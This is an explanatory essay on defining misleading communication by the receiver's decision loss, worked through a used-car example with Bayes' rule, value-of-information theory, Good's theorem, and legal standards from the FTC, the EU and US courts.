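# Misleading as Decision Loss: Defining Misleading Communication by What It Costs the Receiver

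## From false statements to worse decisions

Lying is the familiar way to mislead, but a speaker can also mislead using only true sentences, and a falsehood that every listener sees through misleads nobody. Some definitions of misleading communication therefore concern the literal truth of the words, while others concern the accuracy of the beliefs they produce. Another definition comes from decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when she does not know all the relevant facts. It holds that a message misleads to the extent that the receiver makes a worse choice after hearing it than she would have made under some stated alternative, such as hearing the full facts or hearing nothing. The shortfall is her decision loss, which several writers call regret.

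A used-car seller can mislead a buyer with a true statement. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016) asked 550 online participants to imagine selling a car on eBay. Twice in the past year the car had failed to start and a mechanic had to fix it, but it drove smoothly and had started without trouble last week at minus 5 degrees Fahrenheit. A buyer emails to ask whether the car has ever had problems. One group of participants could either admit the breakdowns or mention only the smooth drive and the cold start, and 71 per cent chose the evasive reply. Another group could either admit the breakdowns or write that the car had never had problems, and 55 per cent chose the lie. The lie was less popular even though the experimenters had given it an 80 per cent chance of earning the one-dollar bonus, compared with 60 per cent for the evasion and 30 per cent for the truth.

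The researchers call the evasive reply paltering, the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. Imaginary sales on a website are weak evidence of how often real sellers palter, but the researchers also questioned 184 executives on a negotiation course. Of these, 52 per cent admitted to paltering in some or most of their negotiations, while 21 per cent admitted to outright lies. Once the truth comes out, the palterer tends to insist "I told the truth" and the target tends to reply "I was misled". Both can be right, because they are judging different things.

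### Statement, belief and decision

A critic of the eBay reply can examine its words, the belief they produced in the buyer, or the choice she then made. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Sobel (2019) formally defines these separately as lying, deception and damage. He matches them to the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker says, how the audience interprets it and what follows from it.

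The statement test is the easiest to apply, since a critic needs only the accepted meaning of the words and the facts. American perjury law works this way. In a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston answered, truthfully, that the company had held an account in Zurich for about six months, but he did not mention that he had personally held a large Swiss account for years. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the perjury statute does not cover a literally true but unresponsive answer, even if the witness meant to mislead. According to *Perjury Cases*, a section of the US Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, the jury considers whether the witness believed his answer was true, not whether he meant to divert the questioner.

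The Court reasoned that the questioner is responsible for noticing an evasion and pressing for a full answer. That rule makes sense in a courtroom, where a trained lawyer can ask a witness under oath another question, but it works poorly for a buyer who is corresponding by email and doesn't know what to ask next. The statement test also fails in the opposite direction, because a lie may deceive nobody. Sobel's example is a letter of recommendation that overstates a candidate's ability. If readers expect the exaggeration and discount it, they end up with accurate beliefs.

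Under the belief test, the critic compares what the receiver believes with the truth. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose account *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) reproduces, counts a signal as misinformation if it makes the actual state of affairs seem less likely or some other state seem more likely. He calls misinformation deception only if the sender transmits it systematically and benefits from it at the receiver's expense, so payoffs enter his account only after beliefs. The belief test counts Bronston and the evasive car seller as misleading, but not the discounted letter of recommendation. However, it doesn't show whether the false belief mattered to anybody.

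Consumer regulators have long considered how deception affects people's decisions. In a policy letter to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, defines a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what she buys or does (FTC, 1983). The practice can be an omission as well as a statement. The FTC treats injury and materiality as the same concept: "Injury exists if consumers would have chosen differently but for the deception."

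The European Union adopted a similar rule in its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under Article 6, a seller can mislead "even if the information is factually correct", if its presentation deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer and leads her to a transaction decision she would not otherwise have taken. The article covers, among other things, the results of tests on the product. Article 7 extends the rule to the omission of material information. The directive is still in use, and its latest amendments began to apply on 27 September 2026, according to the European Commission.

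American securities law uses different tests for penalties and damages. According to *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission can penalise a company for a material misstatement without evidence that any investor relied on it, but damages at trial typically depend on the loss the misstatement caused. The paper also describes an old debate in which one side holds that what matters is whether the receiver would have acted differently if she had known everything.

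All of these rules depend on whether the decision was different, but a definition by decision loss must establish whether it was worse and by how much, which requires some numbers.

### A used car that passed its test

The seller is the speaker and the buyer is the receiver. (Many economists call the speaker the "sender".) The state is the fact that the buyer's choice depends on, here the true condition of the car. The car may be sound, need a new gearbox, or have hidden crash damage. The buyer does not know which, but she has a prior, which is the probability she gives each state before the seller speaks. Her decision problem consists of her options, buying or declining, and the payoff of each option in each state. Declining has a payoff of 0 in every state. The other figures are as follows.

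| State of the car | Prior | Payoff of buying | Chance of passing the test | Prior × chance | Posterior after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5 | +10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Needs a gearbox | 0.2 | −5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Hidden crash damage | 0.3 | −20 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.125 |

Before she hears anything, the buyer compares the expected payoffs of her options, multiplying each payoff by the probability of its state and adding the results. Buying gives 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2 and declining gives 0, so she declines.

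The seller now tells her, truthfully, that the car has passed its roadworthiness test. Sound cars and cars with bad gearboxes always pass, and crashed cars are assumed to pass one time in three. The gearbox figure is consistent with Britain's test, the MOT, which does not cover the condition of the engine, clutch or gearbox, according to the government's guide *Car parts checked at an MOT* (2015).

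Bayes' rule gives the buyer's posterior, her probabilities after the message. For a state *s* and a message *m*,

$$P(s \mid m) = \frac{P(m \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(m \mid s')\,P(s')}$$

She multiplies the prior of each state by the chance of hearing the message in that state, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to one. The three products in the table are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 gives 0.625 for a sound car, 0.25 for a bad gearbox and 0.125 for crash damage. This assumes the seller would mention a pass whenever the car had one. If he were more likely to mention it for some cars than for others, she would have to allow for that too.

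Under her posterior, buying has an expected payoff of 0.625 × 10 − 0.25 × 5 − 0.125 × 20 = 2.5, so she buys. If the car has crash damage, she loses 20, even though everything the seller said was true and she reasoned correctly. If he had said nothing, she would have declined and lost nothing.

The three tests give different results for this sentence. The seller passes the statement test whatever the car's condition. If the car has crash damage, the message is clearly misleading under the belief test, because it lowered the buyer's probability of crash damage from 0.3 to 0.125.

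The car with the bad gearbox is a harder case. The message raised the probability of the true state from 0.2 to 0.25, because passing the test is evidence against crash damage and the gearbox has no effect on the result. By that measure alone, the buyer's beliefs improved, but she buys a car she would otherwise have left alone and loses 5. Skyrms's definition counts the message as misleading, because it also raised the probability that the car is sound from 0.5 to 0.625, and the car is not sound. Taken literally, however, his definition also counts the same message about a sound car as misleading, because the message makes a gearbox fault look more likely. Yet that buyer ends up 10 better off than if she had heard nothing.

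### Why count the loss

The case for defining misleading communication by decision loss starts from the buyer's need to make a choice. On this view, an accurate belief was worth having because it would help her choose well. Speakers seem to see it the same way, since 88 per cent of the executives Rogers and colleagues questioned said that when they paltered, it was to get a better deal.

Measuring the loss also shows how misleading a statement is, whereas the statement test gives only a yes or a no. The sentence about the roadworthiness test causes a loss four times as large for the buyer of the crashed car as for the buyer of the car with the bad gearbox. A critic also doesn't need to decide first which of two mistaken beliefs is further from the truth, which, as Sobel points out, can be measured in many ways.

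Sobel defines deception in terms of beliefs and uses a separate term for the harm. He still thinks it makes sense for the FTC to include harm in its concept of deception, because the agency's guidelines are meant to protect consumers and promote efficient outcomes.

Philosophers usually make intention part of deception, but an honest seller who didn't know about the crash would cause the same loss of 20. Decision loss therefore measures the effect of a message, and anyone who wants to blame the speaker must also consider what he knew and meant. Decision loss is also harder to apply than a test of truth. A critic can check a sentence against the car's records, but to calculate a loss she must know the buyer's options and payoffs and what the buyer would have done otherwise. Bertomeu and Cheynel draw a similar contrast between policing untruths, which an authority can do by comparing messages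 with a shared language, and penalizing deception, which requires a more complex assessment of how people decided.

One difficulty is choosing whose decision to evaluate. A dealer who wants the car for spare parts may profit from a wreck that would be a bad purchase for a commuter. The FTC's standard is a reasonable consumer or, when a seller targets a particular group such as the terminally ill, an ordinary member of that group. This works for advertising but is less helpful when a speaker addresses strangers whose purposes are unknown.

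Some false impressions don't change any decision. Suppose the buyer wanted this model so much that she would have bought it anyway. The seller's evasions did not make her decision worse, but many people would still say that he misled her.

The reverse problem arises when the receiver lacks the idea itself rather than the right probability. A buyer who has never thought of hidden crash damage has no probability for it to revise. Another buyer may not know that she could pay a mechanic to inspect the car, and if nobody tells her, her decision problem won't include that option.

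The buyer's loss can also depend on what her outcome is compared with. She would have declined the crashed car under either silence or a full account of its history, so her loss is 20 either way. With the sound car, she does 10 better than under silence and as well as under full disclosure. A defender of the seller could argue that the buyer of the crashed car was unlucky rather than misled, because buyers gain 2.5 on average across all the cars about which he could truthfully have said the same thing. Whether that average excuses him depends on the baseline and on whether a critic judges the message before or after the car's condition is known.

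## Measuring the loss with the value of information

Decision theorists worked out how average gains relate to individual losses while studying how much a person should pay for information before making a choice.

In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the decision analyst Ronald Howard used the example of a construction company bidding for a contract to show how to value information. The lowest bid wins, and no company can see the others' bids. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could tell the company the lowest competing bid in advance. The company would then bid just below it, or stay out if that price would not cover its costs. The most it should pay the clairvoyant is its expected profit with this knowledge minus its expected profit without it.

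### Perfect and imperfect information

Write *u(a, s)* for the payoff of option *a* in state *s*, and *P(s)* for the receiver's prior. Without any information, she can do no better than choose the option with the highest expected payoff:

$$V_0 = \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

With perfect information, she learns the state first and then chooses the best option for it. The value of perfect information is the average of those best payoffs minus what she could expect without it:

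$$\text{VPI} = \sum_s P(s)\,\max_a u(a,s) \;-\; V_0$$

With perfect information, the car buyer would buy a sound car, for a payoff of 10, and decline any other. Half the cars are sound, so her expected payoff would be 0.5 × 10 = 5. Without information she declines every car and gets 0, so perfect information is worth 5 to her.

A test report is an imperfect signal, because it changes her probabilities without settling the matter. After each message *m* she chooses the best option under her posterior, and the value of the signal is the average over all the messages she might hear:

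$$\text{VOI} = \sum_m P(m)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid m)\,u(a,s) \;-\; V_0$$

The buyer hears of a pass with probability 0.8, buys, and expects 2.5. She hears of a failure with probability 0.2, declines, and gets 0. The report is therefore worth 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, which leaves her 3 short of what she would get with perfect information.

That shortfall comes from the two kinds of car that she buys and would have declined had she known their condition.

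| State and test result | Probability | Her choice | Her payoff | Best possible payoff | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, passes | 0.5 | Buy | +10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs a gearbox, passes | 0.2 | Buy | −5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Crash damage, passes | 0.1 | Buy | −20 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Crash damage, fails | 0.2 | Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gearbox cars account for 1 of the missing 3, and crashed cars that pass account for the other 2. A stricter test for crash damage could recover the 2, but recovering the 1 would require a different kind of inspection.

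Before Howard's paper, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, called the entries in the loss column opportunity losses. A person's opportunity loss is the difference between the best payoff in a state and the payoff she gets. Raiffa and Schlaifer prove that the expected payoff of any source of information equals a constant minus its expected opportunity loss, so minimising expected loss leads to the same choices as maximising expected payoff. In the car example the constant is 5. Without the report, a buyer declines every car and misses a gain of 10 half the time, so her expected loss is 5 and her expected payoff is 0. With the report, her expected loss falls to 3 and her expected payoff rises to 2.

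Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that it is never worth spending more on further information than the opportunity loss that remains. Before the test result arrives, that limit is 3. Once the buyer hears that the car passed, she has a 0.25 chance of losing 5 and a 0.125 chance of losing 20, so her expected loss is 3.75. That is the most she should pay a mechanic, even one who never makes a mistake.

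### The average and the single case

The report's value of 2 is an ex ante figure, an average taken before the state of any particular car is fixed. The interim figure is the value of one message given the car's actual state. Compared with declining, news of a pass is worth +10, −5 or −20, depending on the car.

A third number, 2.5, lies between these. It is the gain the buyer expects once she has heard of the pass but does not yet know the state. Raiffa and Schlaifer define the value of a single test result as the expected gain from changing her choice because of it, and Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, build a general theory of measuring information on the value of a single piece of news. This expected gain can never be negative, because it compares her new choice with her old one using her new probabilities, and the new choice is the best available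 under those probabilities.

The ex ante figure is right for judging a reporting policy, such as a rule that sellers must always disclose test results, and the interim figure is right for judging how a single message affected a single buyer. A loss of 20 on one crashed car does not justify abolishing the test, since the test produces an average gain of 2, but that average gain does not compensate the person who bought the car.

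### Why free information should not hurt

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. A gambler who knows only that the champion jockey will ride a certain horse may calculate a different probability of its winning than a gambler who knows much more about the race. On the theory of probability Ayer was criticising, each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good replied in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) by proving that a person who maximises her expected payoff never expects to do worse by using free evidence. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the statistician Leonard Savage had published a proof in 1954.

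The proof is short. For each option *a* and message *m*, define

$$g(a,m) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(m \mid s)\,u(a,s)$$

This is the part of the option's expected payoff that comes from the cases in which the receiver hears *m*. If she ignores the message, she must choose one option for all of these cases together. Call the best such option *a*₀. If she uses the message, she can choose a different option for each *m*. Since *a*₀ is always among the options available to her, the best option after any message is at least as good as *a*₀. Adding up over the messages gives

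$$\sum_m \max_a g(a,m) \;\ge\; \sum_m g(a_0,m) \;=\; \max_a \sum_m g(a,m)$$

The left side is her expected payoff if she uses the message, and the right side is her expected payoff if she ignores it. The two are equal only if *a*₀ is still a best choice after every message. In the car example, buying contributes +2 from the cars that pass and −4 from the cars that fail, while declining contributes 0 from both. A buyer who ignores the report expects −2 from buying and 0 from declining, so she declines. A buyer who uses it buys if the car passes and declines if it fails, which gives her an expected payoff of 2.

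The result depends on several assumptions, some of which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out with examples of how they can fail.

- The information is free. A buyer who pays 3 for a report worth 2 ends up 1 worse off.
- Getting the information does not change the state or the options. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked whether he is sure that it is dry, he says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check.
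- The receiver will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option, and she is certain of this beforehand. Without that certainty, Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information*, rationality can require her to refuse free and relevant information. Suppose the car buyer knows that she misreads a failure notice as a pass with probability *q*. The report is then worth 2 − 4*q* to her, and if she misreads more than half of the failures she should not look at it.
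- She has an exact probability for every state. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that the theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise probabilities, such as a buyer who can only put the chance of crash damage somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5.
- Nobody else behaves differently because she has the information. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give the example of games in which it pays to move first, where the second player does worse if she can see the first player's move. Imagine two drivers approaching a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. If she can see him drive onto it, she has to wait, and he drives onto it because he knows that she can see him. If she couldn't see him, he would have to worry that she might enter too.
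- Her choice is not itself evidence about the state. The theorem holds in Savage's decision theory, which keeps states and options separate, but it fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an option partly by what choosing it indicates about the world. Skyrms's case is a version of Newcomb's problem. A box contains a million dollars only if a fairly reliable predictor expected the player to take it alone and leave a second box, which visibly contains a thousand. The predictor offers her a look inside first and warns that the predictions are just as accurate for people who look. An evidential decision theorist would refuse, because she knows that after looking she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both is a sign that the million is missing.

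The proof also uses the receiver's own probabilities throughout. It therefore shows only that she cannot expect to lose by listening, which is weaker than showing that she will not lose on average. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson distinguished these two claims in a 1931 article that Torsell rediscovered as a forerunner of Good's. In one of Hosiasson's arguments, a bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies of events, and over a series of bets she wins at least as much with more evidence as with less. Another argument drops the assumption about frequencies, and its conclusion is only about the gains the bettor expects.

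### A true report that loses money

A speaker can exploit the gap between expected and actual gains without lying. Suppose the seller retests each car until it passes. A crashed car has a one-in-three chance of passing each test, regardless of earlier results, so it needs three attempts on average. The other cars pass the first time. The seller then truthfully tells every buyer that the car has passed.

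The buyer assumes that he tested the car once. Her posterior probability that the car is sound is therefore 0.625, as before, and she buys, expecting to gain 2.5. But she now hears the same sentence about every car, so she buys every car. Her average payoff is −2, which is what she expected from buying before she heard anything, when she chose to decline. If she had ignored the report, she would have got 0.

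Her prior and her use of Bayes' rule are correct, but she assumes that the seller reports a pass only 1/3 of the time when the car has crash damage. In fact he reports a pass every time. With the right number, her posterior would equal her prior and she would decline, so the report would be worth 0 to her, consistent with Good's theorem. Retesting thus eliminates the 2 that an honest report would have been worth, and her wrong model of how the seller selects his message loses her another 2.

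Skyrms's generalisation of the theorem shows that the proof needs very few assumptions about how a person learns, as long as she trusts the beliefs she is about to acquire. Trust here means that if she supposes she will soon give something a probability of 0.625, her probability for it on that supposition must already be 0.625. The car buyer satisfies this condition, so she expects the report to help her. But only half of the cars to which she gives a 0.625 chance of being sound are sound. Her error is therefore in trusting her future beliefs, even though that trust is internally consistent.

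The buyer's loss depends on how many times the seller is willing to test the car. In the next table, the seller tests until the car passes or he reaches a fixed limit, and he admits the failure if it never passes. The table compares a buyer who believes the seller tests only once with a buyer who knows the limit.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that a crashed car passes | Average payoff, buyer who assumes one test | Average payoff, buyer who knows the limit |
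|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.70 | −0.22 | 0 |
| No limit | 1 | −2 | 0 |

With two attempts, both buyers still buy the cars that pass, so they lose the same amount from the second attempt, and the mistaken buyer's ignorance costs her nothing more. With three attempts, the better-informed buyer stops buying, while the mistaken buyer keeps buying and starts to lose money.

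Repeated testing would be harmless if the seller reported every result. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that a decision maker who has the full record of successes and failures usually doesn't need to know why the experimenter stopped. If the seller reported two failures followed by a pass, the buyer could tell that the car had crash damage, because cars without crash damage always pass. She could do this even if she didn't know he had planned to keep testing until it passed. She needs to know his stopping rule only because he reports only the last test.

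Suspicion can also leave the buyer worse off. If she assumes that every seller retests, she will decline every car, and she gives up an average gain of 2 if the seller is honest. Now suppose that a quarter of sellers retest without limit, and that the buyer knows this but cannot tell which ones they are. Buying the cars that pass gives her 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 on average, so she is right to trust the reports. The customers of the retesting sellers still lose 2 on average, even though they have made no mistake about sellers in general. Good's theorem implies that listening won't make a well-informed receiver worse off on average across all the speakers she might meet, but this doesn't hold for each speaker separately.

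### The general formula

In all of these cases, the receiver's payoff after the message falls short of, or exceeds, her payoff in some alternative situation. Let *b* stand for that alternative, the baseline, and let *V_b(s)* be the average payoff she would have in state *s* under it. Let *a(m)* be the option that she actually chooses after message *m*. The decision loss from one message in one state is

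$$L_b(m,s) = V_b(s) - u\big(a(m),s\big)$$

A positive number means that she did worse than under the baseline, and a negative number means that she did better. For a whole reporting policy, the ex ante loss is the average of this over states and messages:

$$L_b = \sum_s P(s)\Big[\,V_b(s) - \sum_m P(m \mid s)\,u\big(a(m),s\big)\Big]$$

Here *P(s)* is the actual frequency of each state, and *P(m | s)* is the actual probability that the speaker sends message *m* in state *s*. The receiver's beliefs affect the result only through her choices. The formula can therefore give a positive loss in the retesting seller's case, even though all the customers expected to gain. The loss is 2 if the baseline is silence and 7 if it is perfect information, and the formula does not determine which baseline to use.

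To judge a single message, a critic needs to know the receiver's options and payoffs, the choice she made and her baseline payoff. To judge a policy, the critic also needs to know how often each state occurs and how often each message is sent in that state. The baseline payoff is often the hardest to establish because it depends on a choice the receiver didn't actually make. If the baseline is perfect information, the critic can calculate it as the best payoff available in the true state. If the baseline is silence, the critic has to work out what the receiver believed beforehand and what she would have done given those beliefs.

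The payoffs can be easier to find than they seem, because the formula uses only the differences between them. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a manager deciding how much stock to order. The full profit from an order is hard to work out because it is unclear what share of the purchasing, receiving and accounting costs belongs to that order. But if those costs hardly depend on the size of the order, they cancel when the manager subtracts the profit on one quantity from the profit on another. The car buyer's payoffs are already differences, with declining set at 0, so her critic needs to know only how much better or worse off she would be with each type of car than without it.

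## What the loss is measured against

The buyer of the crashed car may have lost 20 or nothing, depending on which baseline a critic uses to calculate *V_b(s)*, her payoff under that baseline. At least eight baselines are plausible, and a second buyer helps to distinguish them. This keen buyer values a sound car at 16 instead of 10, but her other payoffs are the same as the ordinary buyer's. Before she hears anything, she expects 0.5 × 16 − 0.2 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 from buying, so she would buy. After hearing that the car passed its test, she expects 0.625 × 16 − 0.25 × 5 − 0.125 × 20 = 6.25 and still buys. If the car has crash damage, she loses 20 like the ordinary buyer, but she would have bought it even if the seller had never written to her.

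### Without the message

The simplest baseline is the choice the receiver would have made on her prior. If *a*₀ is that choice, then

$$V_b(s) = u(a_0, s)$$

With this baseline, a critic asks whether the receiver was better off for listening, which the receiver also needs to know when she decides whether to open the seller's next email. The baseline also lets a speaker withhold valuable information, as long as what he does say makes nobody worse off. By Good's theorem, a positive average loss against the receiver's prior is a sign that she has misunderstood how the speaker chooses his messages, as the retesting seller's customers did.

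The keen buyer's loss is 0 when measured against her prior, even if the seller knew about the crash and chose his words to hide it. By this measure, a receiver is harder to mislead the more firmly she is already set on a bad choice.

Sobel raises two objections to using the prior. One is that a critic may condemn a message whose content didn't affect what the receiver believed. Suppose a website requires the seller to reply to the ordinary buyer, and he writes in a language she can't read. She takes the prompt reply as a good sign and buys the crashed car. She loses 20 relative to her prior, but she would have lost 20 whatever he had written in that language, even a full account of the crash.

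The other objection is that a speaker may have no innocent message to send, which is also true of this seller. Sobel is discussing beliefs here, and he notes that the problem arises only outside equilibrium, when someone misjudges how the other behaves. If the receiver interprets every message correctly, her posteriors average to her prior, so at least one message must leave the true state no less probable than before.

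A message can worsen a decision without lowering the probability the receiver gives to the truth. Suppose that cold, mild and warm days are equally common, and that a forecaster may say only "cold" or "warm", choosing at random on mild days. A traveller loses nothing if her clothes suit the weather, 1 if they are one step out and 4 if they are two steps out. Without a forecast, she would pack for mild weather. When she hears "warm", warm weather is twice as likely as mild, so she packs light clothes. When she hears "cold", she packs heavy ones for the same reason. On a mild day, either word leaves her probability of mild weather at 1/3, but she loses 1, and she would have lost nothing without the forecast. Yet the forecasts halve her average loss, from 2/3 to 1/3.

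Sobel also points out that partial disclosure passes the test whenever it leaves the receiver better off than no disclosure would. A seller might tell a buyer about worn tyres, which gets her 200 off the price, and hide a faulty gearbox, which would have got her another 1,000 off. She is 200 better off than if she had acted on her prior, so the test does not count the seller as misleading her.

Silence looks like the same baseline, but people draw conclusions from silence. If ∅ stands for saying nothing, then

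$$V_b(s) = u\big(a(\varnothing), s\big)$$

Sobel treats silence as a message and notes that it need not leave the receiver's beliefs at her prior. Suppose sellers keep quiet about failed tests, and a proportion *r* of those whose cars passed mention the pass. When the keen buyer hears nothing, the car may be one of the 0.2 of all cars that failed, on which she would lose 20, or one of the 0.8 × (1 − *r*) that passed without a mention, on which she would gain 6.25 on average. Buying is then worthwhile only if 5 × (1 − *r*) is greater than 4, so *r* must be below 0.2. If she thinks more than one in five sellers with a pass would mention it, she declines after silence, and the seller's message about the crashed car cost her 20. If she thinks fewer would, she buys after silence too, and the message cost her nothing.

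What silence conveys depends on what a helpful speaker would have mentioned. Craswell's study of misrepresentation in American law, *Taking Information Seriously* (2006), uses an example from the philosopher Paul Grice. A man tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a petrol station three blocks away. She can infer that, as far as he knows, it is still in business, because otherwise the remark would be useless to her. But she can't infer from his leaving out the price that he doesn't know it, because people don't normally mention everything they know.

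Silence is a poor baseline when saying nothing would have misled the receiver just as badly. If the driver says she is walking to that petrol station, and a bystander who knows it has closed tells her it is three blocks away, she loses nothing compared with silence, since she was going there anyway.

Another way to take a message away is to imagine that the receiver never noticed it. *Formalizing Deception*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, builds a definition on this idea. A police officer, Alice, has to decide whether a suspect, Bob, is guilty. She gets 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. An onlooker, Judy, has the same goal as Alice, but she also knows whether Bob is guilty and how Alice will react to everything she observes. A set of observations is deceptive if Judy would prefer Alice to decide with all memory of it erased. If *O* is everything the receiver observed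 and *D* is the part that Judy erases, the baseline is

$$V_b(s) = \max_{D \subseteq O} u\big(a(O \setminus D), s\big)$$

Since Alice doesn't know that anything is missing, she can't treat the gap as bad news. When the receiver has heard only one message, erasing it returns her to her prior, so the keen buyer again loses 0. Several messages can interact. If two garages have each truthfully passed the crashed car, either report alone is enough to persuade the ordinary buyer. Erasing one doesn't change her decision, but erasing both makes her decline, so the pair is deceptive although neither report is deceptive on its own.

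The post lists some uncomfortable results of its definition. If an honest, innocent suspect admits that he was the last person seen with the victim, and this pushes Alice towards a conviction, the admission counts as deceptive. If he invents a better alibi and she believes it, the lie does not count as deceptive, because it leads her to the right decision. The post defends these results on the grounds that Alice cares more about deciding correctly than about having an accurate picture of events. One commenter objected that Alice might reasonably want Bob never to lie to her, even when the lie would help, and that the definition gives her no way to express this. Another doubted that any single formalism could cover both information that leads to a false belief and an action intended to have that effect.

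### With more knowledge

Against full knowledge of the state, the baseline is the best payoff available:

$$V_b(s) = \max_a u(a, s)$$

This gives Raiffa and Schlaifer's opportunity loss, which is 20 for both buyers, whatever they would have done otherwise. But it holds a speaker responsible for facts he didn't know. Even a garage that tests every car once and honestly reports the result causes the ordinary buyer an average loss of 3.

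Measuring loss against full information also assumes that the receiver has unlimited time and attention. Craswell argues that full disclosure is usually impossible, because even a simple contract involves far more facts than anyone could communicate. The risk of poor-quality goods alone includes dozens or even hundreds of separate risks. Consumers who face too many warnings may also take little notice of any of them. If a buyer reads two random lines of a 40-line report on a car, she has one chance in 20 of reading the line about the crash.

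Legislatures and courts therefore have to choose what matters most. When the US Congress required nutritional labels on food in 1990, it listed nine nutrients, though Craswell notes that dozens of others might be relevant to consumers. He also describes a California case, *Reed v. King* (1983), in which the buyers of a house learned that a multiple murder had happened there some years earlier. The court worried that sellers might have to disclose any fact that could upset some buyers. It ruled that the seller should have disclosed the murders if the buyers could prove that they had significantly reduced the house's market value.

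A critic who wants to allow for honest ignorance can use what the speaker knew. If *k* is everything he knew that was relevant to the decision, and *a(k)* is what the receiver would have chosen had she known it too, then

$$V_b(s) = u\big(a(k), s\big)$$

If the seller knew about the crash, both buyers would have declined had they known what he knew, so each has lost 20. If he knew only that the car had passed, both would have bought it knowing what he knew, so each has lost 0. If he also knew of an option the buyer had never thought of, such as hiring a mechanic, *a(k)* has to allow for that option too.

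Under this baseline, speakers benefit from not finding out. A dealer who suspects crash damage has a reason not to look for it. Craswell notes that firms can escape a disclosure rule by staying ignorant if their liability depends on what they actually knew. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman was concerned about firms that pay to discover things, such as an oil company that might stop surveying land if it had to tell landowners what its expensive surveys revealed. Craswell answers that this concern disappears if the rule also requires firms to gather the information, as mandatory testing programmes do.

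A critic can do something similar by counting what the speaker should have known as part of *k*. According to Craswell, the FTC assumes that most sellers who make a claim also imply that they have a reasonable basis for it. A firm may advertise a cold remedy when scientific opinion on it is mixed, but not when current science gives no reasonable basis for believing it works. To decide how much evidence is reasonable, the FTC considers what further tests would cost, how much they would reveal, and what consumers would lose if they never heard a true claim.

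### With a better message

Sobel compares a message with the others that the speaker could have sent, and he calls it damaging if one of them would have left the receiver better off. If *a(n)* is her choice after message *n*, then

$$V_b(s) = \max_n u\big(a(n), s\big)$$

This avoids both of his objections to the prior. The seller who wrote in a foreign language caused no loss by his choice of words, because no other words would have helped. And if a speaker has a finite number of messages to choose from, at least one is always harmless. If the seller of the crashed car could have mentioned the damage and the buyers would have believed him, each buyer has lost 20.

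However, the alternative messages don't have to be true. A seller who knows only that the car passed could have lied and said that it failed, and both buyers would have declined it. His honest statement therefore counts as damaging because of a lie he had no reason to tell. This case cannot arise in Sobel's own model, where the speaker always knows the state, but similar cases can. If employers expect referees to exaggerate, an accurate letter of recommendation may lose a good candidate the job. The employer would have hired her and been better off if the referee had exaggerated as usual, so the accurate letter is damaging. A critic can prevent such results by comparing the message only with alternatives that the speaker believed to be true.

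Sobel also shows that a damaging message can come from a speaker who is worth listening to. In one of his examples, a receiver who reasons correctly knows that the speaker will sometimes steer her towards a worse choice. She can avoid this only by ignoring him altogether, which would leave her worse off on average.

Sobel's comparison leaves out the drawbacks of a better message. An advertiser addresses many people, and a change that helps some of them may confuse others. Craswell had addressed this problem in a 1985 article, *Interpreting Deceptive Advertising*. His definition, as quoted in Rubin's *Regulation of Information and Advertising* (2008), treats an advertisement as legally deceptive only if it leaves some consumers with a false belief and "could be cost-effectively changed to reduce the resulting injury". Rubin adds that the cost of a change includes any information lost by consumers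 whom the original advertisement did not deceive.

Let *u_i* and *a_i* be the payoffs and choices of each person *i* who sees the advertisement, and let *c* be the cost of researching and publishing it. An advertisement *m* that leaves a false belief is then deceptive if there is an alternative *n* for which

$$\sum_i \Big[u_i\big(a_i(n),s\big) - u_i\big(a_i(m),s\big)\Big] > c(n) - c(m)$$

The baseline is the alternative with the largest gain after costs. Suppose 1,000 people see an advertisement that misleads 100 of them, each of whom loses 20. A longer version would prevent 60 of the mistakes, saving 1,200, but 200 other readers would give up before reaching the useful part and lose 5 each, or 1,000 altogether. The net gain of 200 exceeds the extra 100 in printing costs, so the original is deceptive. If 250 readers gave up, the longer version would do more harm than good, and the original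 would not be deceptive, though it would still mislead 100 people.

The FTC and the courts estimate some of these quantities by experiment. According to Craswell, researchers show the original advertisement and an improved version to panels of consumers and count how many people each version misleads. The difference roughly indicates how much of the deception the advertiser could have avoided.

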